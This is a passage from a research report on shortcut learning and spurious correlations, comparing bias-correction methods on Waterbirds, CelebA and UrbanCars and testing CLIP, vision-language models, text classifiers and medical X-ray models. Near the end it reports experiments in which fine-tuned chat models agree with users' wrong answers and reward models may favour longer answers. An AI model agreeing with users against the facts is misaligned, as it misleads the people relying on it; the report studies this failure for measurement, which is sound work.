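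Besides the usual settings, JTT needs a number of passes for the first network and a value for λ. Liu and colleagues chose all of these by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They also tested choosing settings by average accuracy, which does not require group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data for both ways of choosing. CVaR DRO repeatedly trains on whichever fraction of the examples currently has the highest loss.

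| Dataset and basis for choosing settings | DivDis | JTT | LfF | CVaR DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 85.6% | 86.7% | 78.0% | 75.9% |
| Waterbirds, average | 81.0% | 62.5% | 44.1% | 62.0% |
| CelebA, worst group | 55.0% | 81.1% | 77.2% | 64.4% |
| CelebA, average | 55.0% | 40.6% | 24.4% | 36.1% |

LfF and JTT lost between 24 and 53 points. Average accuracy was higher with longer training and weaker penalties on large weights, which allow a network to memorise the conflicting examples. JTT's performance also depended on how long its first network trained. On Waterbirds, it did well with 40 to 60 passes through the data and worse outside that range.

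DivDis lost less than 5 points on Waterbirds under the different selection rule, and further tests suggest that labelled data from the training distribution would be enough to choose its hyperparameters. On CelebA it lost nothing, but its accuracy was a poor 55.0% under both rules, so this stability is of limited value. DivDis also uses labelled examples from the new setting, which the other methods in the table did not receive for training.

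A little group information can help a lot. With only 119 group-labelled validation pictures, a tenth of the usual number, JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. Someone must still know which bias to label. Of the methods here, only Kumar's avoided both group labels and tuning, by fixing the amount of blur in advance, and it has been tested only once.

### Finding the bias through explanations

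Another approach is to infer the bias from the model's behaviour and then correct it. Delzer and Bender tested this in their 2026 reproducibility study. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on five image datasets and applied five corrections to the same biased networks. The study's validation groups were tiny, which made model selection unreliable.

In the simplest dataset, Squares, the task is to classify a small red square as dark or bright, and the bias is the brightness of the background. The other datasets pair a task with a bias in the same way: smiling with the strength of a watermark, blond hair with gender, tumours with a hospital's colour cast, and the maturity of ovarian follicles with their size. Every dataset except the follicle one has two versions, one with the bias tied to both classes and one with it tied to a single class.

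Four of the corrections need group labels: Group DRO, last-layer retraining, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. The last two estimate the direction in a network's internal features that represents the bias. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

Delzer and Bender ran these four methods first with true labels and then with labels from SpRAy, a tool that makes a heatmap of the evidence behind each answer and groups similar heatmaps. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so they drew the clusters by hand. Even though they knew what they were looking for, they got no usable labels for either version of the blond-hair data. In the smiling dataset, SpRAy assigned 30 photographs to one of the rare groups, but only 20% of them belonged there.

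The fifth correction, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. A generative model alters an image just enough to change the biased network's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the class has changed too. If brightening the background changes the prediction from "dark square" to "bright square", the teacher judges that the class is still "dark square", and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with that label. CFKD can therefore create conflicting examples even when the training set has none.

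The table gives unbiased accuracy for the datasets on which SpRAy's labels were good enough to use.

| Method | Squares, both classes | Squares, one class | Smiling, both classes | Tumours, one class | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 51.1% | 68.1% | 51.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 52.1% | 68.8% | 54.0% | 77.5% | 76.1% |
| Group DRO | 64.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 77.0% | 73.5% |
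| P-ClArC | 76.1% | 76.2% | 64.6% | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 86.8% | 90.4% | 57.0% | 75.8% | 68.8% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 91.5% | 79.6% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

Even when the other methods had true labels, CFKD came first on six of the nine dataset versions and second on two. RR-ClArC came second overall. CFKD failed on the version of the tumour data where the bias was tied to one class, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because judging an altered tissue image takes expert knowledge.

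CFKD's lead depends on its teacher, which in these experiments was a network trained on data without the bias, standing in for a human expert. It judged four altered images for each of the 1,000 or more originals, which is a lot of supervision, even without group labels. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, most of which the network already classified perfectly. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. The study did not compare CFKD with LfF, JTT or DivDis.

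For text, candidate cues are easier to name and check. *UNMASK* (2026) screens each candidate on training examples that contain the cue but lack the label it usually goes with. For example, if film reviews that mention an award are mostly positive, it looks at the negative ones that mention an award. If a classifier labels these positive significantly more often than comparable reviews without the cue, it probably relies on the cue. Only cues that pass this screen go on to the more resource-intensive stage, which generates edited texts. Like JTT, the screen needs some conflicting examples in the data.

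### Several shortcuts at once

Most of these methods assume there is one bias to find. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) reported that suppressing one shortcut often strengthened a model's reliance on others. They studied this on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a second object each match the car's label in 95% of the training images.

This can happen because most images that conflict with one shortcut still fit the other. UrbanCars has 8,000 training images. If the two biases vary independently within each class, about 400 images have an atypical background, but about 380 of those have the typical object, and only about 20 conflict with both shortcuts. Giving the 400 more weight makes the background useless as a cue but leaves the object 95% reliable. The network then has to use another cue for the images it used to classify by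 background, and the object is the easiest one available.

Shortcuts also differ in strength. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs in which the background, a watermark or both predicted the class. On test images with mismatched cues, networks trained with predictive backgrounds did worst, those trained with predictive watermarks did best, and those trained with both fell in between. Zhao and colleagues infer that unknowingly removing the weaker cue could increase a network's reliance on the stronger one.

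*Peel, Don't Whack* (November 2026) reports newer measurements on UrbanCars. The middle columns show how many percentage points accuracy is above or below in-distribution accuracy when one or both cues conflict with the label. Sebra, CSI and ShortcutProbe are other methods for handling unlabelled biases.

| Method | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
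| ERM | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% |
| CSI | −8.0 | −8.7 | −52.3 | 24.0% |
| EIIL | −7.2 | −10.1 | −55.9 | 25.1% |
| SPARE, original optimiser | −7.3 | −6.1 | −45.4 | 32.3% |
| Sebra | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 | 60.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5% |
| Peel, hand-made list | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1% |

With ERM, accuracy falls by only 8 to 10 points when one cue is misleading, because the other cue still predicts the right answer, but it falls by 61 points when both are misleading. A developer who tested one suspected bias at a time would badly underestimate the model's reliance on shortcuts.

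CSI, EIIL and SPARE hardly improved on ERM. Sebra did much better in the worst group. Its loss was smaller than ERM's when the background conflicted and larger when the object did, which hints at the Whac-A-Mole pattern, but the larger loss varied by 8 points between runs and may be due to chance. ShortcutProbe reached 88.5% using class labels from a validation set. Peel's 94.1% comes from a version that started from a hand-made list, so somebody had already partly identified the biases.

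## Do large pretrained models and systems in use still fail this way?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a network on one labelled dataset and knew how strongly the bias correlated with the label. Many developers now start from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned images or a large part of the text on the web. These models still make errors when a familiar cue is paired with something unusual. Researchers have more difficulty establishing how often this happens, because the usual definitions refer to the training distribution, which nobody has measured.

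### A training distribution nobody has measured

Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and its successors. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Training brings the lists for matching images and captions closer together. To tell frogs from birds, a user writes "a photo of a frog" and "a photo of a bird", and the model picks the text whose list is more similar to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no training set of frogs and birds.

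This kind of pretraining makes the distinction between signal and bias less clear. A caption may mention the frog, the swamp or both, so recognising swamps is part of the pretraining task. The swamp becomes a bias only when a user asks which animal the picture shows.

Large models might avoid this failure because web data contain many conflicting examples. Suppose one in 10,000 of 400 million pictures shows a frog, and 5% of those frogs are away from water. The training data would then include 2,000 conflicting frogs, compared with 25 in the earlier training set of 1,000 photographs. However, large models might still fail because web data also reproduce real-world correlations. Most pictures of frogs will still show water, and a larger sample from the same source will have the same proportions.

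Nobody has counted how often each animal appears against each background in web data, and companies often keep their training data private. Researchers therefore can't calculate ρ, draw a held-out set from the same distribution, or be sure that a test picture shows a new pairing. Instead, they usually assume that pairings common in the world were common in training, and check whether accuracy falls on uncommon ones. A fall may mean that the model relies on the bias, or only that unusual pictures are harder to classify.

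It is also unclear which cues to check. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a method for finding a vision-language model's associations without first specifying a classification task. Most earlier tools look for subsets of data on which a model does badly at a defined task, so they can't be used without a clear measure of performance.

### CLIP and unusual backgrounds

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, on Waterbirds.

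| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Land birds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The wrong background lowered CLIP's accuracy by 18.2 points for water birds and 8.6 for land birds. The 95% correlation between bird type and background in the Waterbirds training set can't be the cause, because CLIP was not trained on that set. According to the same paper, a variant called CLIPpy was less sensitive to the background after training on only 12 million pairs, so the amount of data is not the only factor.

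CounterAnimal (Wang et al., 2024) uses real photographs from the nature app iNaturalist, which avoids the artificial look of Waterbirds' pasted images. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the dataset covers 45 ImageNet animal classes and divides the photographs into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones. CLIP models did well on the common backgrounds and significantly worse on the uncommon ones.

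Later papers dispute how much of that drop comes from the backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the whole explanation. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that CounterAnimal's creators used CLIP's own accuracy to divide the images into easy and hard sets.

Such a division can produce a gap by itself. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on an animal against either of two backgrounds, and a researcher has 50 photographs of each. The two measured accuracies will differ by about 6 points on average by chance. If the researcher always calls the background with the lower accuracy "hard", the dataset will show an average gap of about 6 points even for a model that ignores backgrounds. The two sets of photographs may also differ in distance, lighting or pose. *Concept Regions Matter* adds that high accuracy doesn't prove that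 a model is using the animal. It introduces COVAR, a dataset of controlled image variants, and tests 18 versions of CLIP on it.

### Does scale remove the problem?

*From What to How* (2025) offers some evidence that scale helps. It searched CLIP models for features that contributed more than expected to confident predictions, and found over 220 failures. Some came from misleading visual cues, others from ambiguous words such as "crane" or from writing in the picture. CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to misleading visual cues, but much worse with ambiguous words and writing. Larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at ranking true examples of a class above misleading ones.

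*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, by Sarridis and co-authors, reports the broadest test, and its results are less favourable. The test covered 194 public models with up to 3.6 billion parameters, pretrained on 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. It measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which has one labelled bias, and on UrbanCars, which has two. The table gives rank correlations across the models.

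| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of pretraining data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition, but model size barely predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%, so their ImageNet scores would have given a developer little help in choosing one that could recognise cars in unusual surroundings.

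The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on pictures where the background and the second object both matched the car, but only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. The correlation between the amount of data and accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and co-authors conclude that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context points to the right answer.

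They also compared models of different sizes with the same pretraining data and image settings. Across 26 such comparisons, the larger model's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average, which they describe as a harmful effect of scale. The changes ranged from −48 to +35 points, with 12 gains and 13 losses. An average of −4.2 is within chance variation given that spread, especially since many of the comparisons share a model. The data support the weaker claim that a larger model is not reliably safer.

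The evidence that cleaner data help is also mixed. Sarridis and co-authors report that models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B, and attribute the gap to curation alone. But DFNDR-2B also went through a further step, dataset reinforcement, and the models trained on the two datasets were of different types. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B are more comparable, because DataComp-1B was filtered from the same kind of pool as CommonPool-1B. Models trained on each averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA those trained on the filtered data scored 81.1% and those trained on the unfiltered data 52.7%.

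Pretraining can still be a large advantage over learning from a biased dataset. The best model for both biases reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.4% on UrbanCars and 89.2% on CelebA without training on either dataset. ERM scored 20.0% on UrbanCars in *Peel, Don't Whack*, and Idrissi and colleagues' tuned Group DRO scored 86.9% on CelebA. These comparisons involve different networks, and picking the best of 194 models requires a test set with group labels. Changing the wording of the text prompts also affected the results, and with 80 alternative templates the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. All the models were far smaller than the largest commercial systems, so the study can't show how those systems behave.

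### Testing models that answer questions about pictures

CLIP only matches images with texts. Large vision-language models such as GPT-4o answer free-form questions about a picture, so the number of possible biases is far greater. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore began with a model's errors and worked back to the cues that might have caused them:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
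2. GPT-4o then reviewed its errors and blamed a misleading cue for 1,717 of them. Human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in all twenty.
4. The researchers kept a question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the cue.

This left 124 questions, which, with the generated pictures that contain the cue, make up the SpuriVerse benchmark. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, and the umbrella may lead a model to answer that it is raining. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, seven of which appear below.

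| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

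All 15 models scored below chance on the original questions. GPT-4o's low score was expected because the benchmark consists of questions it had already got wrong. The low scores of other companies' models are more informative because they suggest that different models are misled by the same cues.

The gap of 35 to 67 points between these questions and ordinary ones overstates the effect of the cues, because the ordinary questions are a random sample and include many easy ones. The fairest comparison is between the generated pictures with and without the cue, but questions were kept only if that gap was large. With only ten pictures of each kind, a model that is 50% accurate on both would by chance show a gap of at least 30 points on 13% of questions. If three such models made independent errors, at least one would show such a gap on about a third of the questions, so some of the 124 may have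 been kept by chance.

Some cases also stretch the meaning of "spurious". One category covers lookalikes, such as a mannequin that a model mistakes for a person. The model may have failed to recognise the signal without any separate cue misleading it.

SpuriVerse shows that such errors occur in many everyday scenes, but not that they are common. People confirmed 194 such errors, which are 1.7% of all GPT-4o's errors on the source questions, although GPT-4o's own screening may have missed others. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

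### Can a model learn to resist cues it has not met?

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on part of the benchmark and tested them on the rest. They split the benchmark by type of cue, so a model trained on misleading umbrellas was tested only on other cues. The columns headed "misleading" give accuracy on the original questions.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2 11B, misleading | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, misleading | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary |
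|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| original misleading questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| generated pictures with the cue | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on the generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on cues the models had not trained on, but it lowered scores on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to avoid shortcuts they had needed to do well on ordinary questions.

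The results could also be explained by a new shortcut. The most prominent cue suggests the wrong answer in every generated picture, so a model could learn to reject that answer. This would raise scores on misleading questions and lower them on ordinary ones, as happened here. Adding ordinary questions to the training set discourages this shortcut, and doing so recovered about half of the lost accuracy. A test set in which the prominent cue was right half the time would help separate the two explanations.

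Prompting helped less but also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions less. When the researchers told GPT-4o that the picture might contain misleading features and asked it to describe them first, its accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original questions and fell from 80.5% to 78.6% on ordinary ones. GPT-4o could evidently use the right cue in many of these pictures but did not do so by default.

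### Which shortcuts do text classifiers use?

With text, researchers can remove a suspected cue and keep the meaning, which gives more direct evidence that a model relies on the cue than a low score does. The tool *UNMASK* automates this for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run, such as whether the second sentence contains "never". The tool keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. After the screening step described earlier, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and a second language model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls significantly, the tool counts the pattern as a shortcut.

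Ravuru and Srivastava, who built the tool, applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models they had further trained on MultiNLI's sentence pairs. Of ten patterns that correlated with a label in the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on one of the strongest, which combines "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of the contradiction label were ten times higher when this pattern was present. A pattern's strong correlation with a label in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the pattern.

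As a check, they ran the tool on film reviews, where the words that go with a positive or negative label mostly express the opinion itself. They tested 13 such patterns and found no reliance on any of them. However, when several patterns occur in one text, the rewriting removes them together, so the measured effect may be larger than that of the pattern being tested.

RoBERTa had stronger pretraining than BERT but did better on only one of two bias tests. On HANS, which uses sentence pairs with misleading word overlap, RoBERTa scored 74% and BERT about 52%. On CivilComments, where mentions of groups such as religious or ethnic minorities correlate with the label "toxic", RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT. One possible reason is that ordinary text contains many sentences that share words but differ in meaning, while the link between group names and hostile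 comments also exists on the web. If so, more pretraining would help only against correlations that don't hold in the pretraining data.

### Restaurant reviews with a misleading topic

With fine-tuning, researchers can again control the training distribution. In an early example, *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) used restaurant reviews selected so that mentions of food correlated with the rating at 0.72. With ordinary training, accuracy was 0.85 on the original dataset and 0.64 on the version with the spurious correlation.

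In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) built a stricter version for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each review had a rating from 0 to 4 and tags for the topics it mentioned. In the training set, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. The test set reversed this link. This is a true bias shift with a diagonal training set, at least for telling high ratings from low ones, though the model still had to read the review to choose between 3 and 4.

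Fine-tuning on these reviews made the model less accurate on the reversed test than fine-tuning on reviews without the correlation. Wichers and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by telling the model in each training prompt that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher ratings. They left this sentence out at test time. Similar sentences about food or shoe size were much less effective.

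Their explanation is that a model told to follow a pattern doesn't learn to follow it unprompted. LearnedMixin works on a similar principle. Once the instruction accounts for the link with ambiance, learning that link in the weights barely reduces the model's loss. Consistent with this, instructions that changed the original model's ratings more also tended to protect better, with a correlation of 0.90. The method needs no bias labels, but the developer must know the bias well enough to describe it.

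Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, repeated the ambiance experiment with other models, using 2,019 training reviews and 4,279 test reviews that contradicted the pattern. After fine-tuning, the models' answers followed the pattern 40.3% of the time on average. A model that used only ambiance would have followed it every time. The network trained on Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.999 came very close to doing this with colour. The pretrained models therefore kept much of their ability to judge a review, even though no training example required them to choose between its tone and its topic. The average excludes runs in which fine-tuning failed to produce the fault, so it would probably be lower if all runs were included.

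Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, then tested consistency training, which trains a model to give similar answers across related prompts or repeated attempts. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, it was about as likely to increase reliance on ambiance as to reduce it. Consistency training need not remove a shortcut, since a model that always follows the same one is already consistent. In two models with 70 billion parameters, reliance fell in nine of ten runs, by 25.5 points on average, but this result is preliminary because it comes from only one random seed.

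### Do reward models favour length and agreement?

Chatbot developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. If people tended to choose longer answers in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length. That would be a bias in this report's sense only if length could change without changing which answer is better. If users want detailed answers, part of the preference for length is legitimate.

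Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first stages of *UNMASK* on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned structure rather than particular words, and the rejected answers tended to be long and heavily formatted. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly. That pattern may be a legitimate signal rather than a bias, because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. They did not test any reward models, so the results describe the benchmark's data, not what any model relies on.

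To show a bias shift, researchers would have to change the link between length and quality. If the longer answer is better in 70% of the training pairs, they could test the reward model on pairs where padding has made the worse answer longer in 70% of cases. A reward model that still prefers the longer answer would be following the bias. A preference for longer answers on ordinary pairs doesn't show that the model is doing so.

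The evidence on models agreeing with users comes closer to a true shift, though it concerns chat models. Wichers and colleagues, and later Africa and Mani, fine-tuned models on greatest common divisor problems in which the user proposed an answer. The bias is the user's answer, which was correct in every training example and wrong in every test example. After about 20 training examples, the models in Africa and Mani's experiments agreed with the wrong answer 77.6% of the time on average. However, the right response in training was always to confirm the user's answer, so the models may have just learned to say yes.

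Africa and Mani also generated several responses from each of these models, used a public reward model to pick the best, and trained the models further on those responses. Agreement with users who were wrong rose in 18 of 20 runs, but only by 1.5 points on average. This suggests that the reward model did little to discourage agreement, but doesn't show whether it had learned to favour agreement from its own training data.

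### Hospital and scanner cues in X-rays

Medical imaging supplied some of the first evidence of shortcuts in models meant for practical use. In 2018 Zech and co-authors studied networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. The networks could also recognise which hospital an image came from, and pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another. Yang and colleagues cite the same study for another cue unrelated to disease, metal tokens in the images. In 2021 DeGrave and co-authors found similar problems in COVID-19 detectors. Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one source and of other patients from another, which made the training set almost diagonal.

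A model can predict pneumonia better than chance just by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 30% of the patients at A have pneumonia but only 2% at B. A model that recognises only the hospital gives every X-ray from A the same high score and every X-ray from B the same low score. The usual measure in medicine, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. This model's AUC is 0.76 across both hospitals but 0.50 within either one, the same as guessing.

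Developers often test such a model on data from another hospital (external validation). A lower score there can have several causes.

| What changes | In terms of S, B and Y | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The pairing | p(B, Y) changes and p(B) stays the same | The same two hospitals, but pneumonia is now equally common at both |
| The equipment | B takes new values | A type of scanner that supplied no training images |
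| The patients | S or its relation to Y changes | Milder cases, or patients with other lung diseases |

Under the 2020 definition, only a change in how the cue is paired with the label is a bias shift. External validation at a single new hospital often changes both the equipment and the patients. A new scanner is a cross-domain problem, and a change of patients could lower the accuracy even of a model that ignores the hospital. If all the new hospital's images come from one scanner, a model can't use the scanner to tell sick patients from healthy ones, so the test removes the cue without pairing it with a different label.

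Developers can test the pairing separately, without data from a new hospital, by selecting test images from A and B so that pneumonia is equally common at both, say 16%. The equipment stays the same, and so do the kinds of case if developers choose at random among each hospital's sick patients and among its healthy ones. The score of the model that uses only the hospital then falls from 0.76 to 0.50, while a model that uses only the lungs should keep its score. If a model passes this test but fails at a third hospital, the cause is more likely to be new equipment or different patients than the pairing.

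Medical models can also fail particular patients without any distribution shift. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies patient groups that developers may not have identified. On MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive-care records, an ordinary model was 80.0% accurate on average but 72.1% accurate in the worst group defined by race and gender. These groups were rare in the data, which may be enough to explain the gap, so the result is not evidence that the model used race or gender as a shortcut. The paper's method, which corrects the classifier along the directions where its errors concentrate, raised the worst group's accuracy by 6.1 points without using group labels.

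They also prove that protecting an incomplete list of groups can harm a group missing from it. Suppose there are only two groups, with 80% and 20% of patients, and ERM has already reached the lowest average loss possible for that type of model. If a developer applies Group DRO to the larger group alone and lowers its loss by 0.02, the smaller group's loss must rise by at least 0.08, since the average would otherwise fall below its minimum. With more groups, the proof shows only that such harm is possible. A hospital can therefore improve a model's score for every group it monitors and still make the model worse for other patients.
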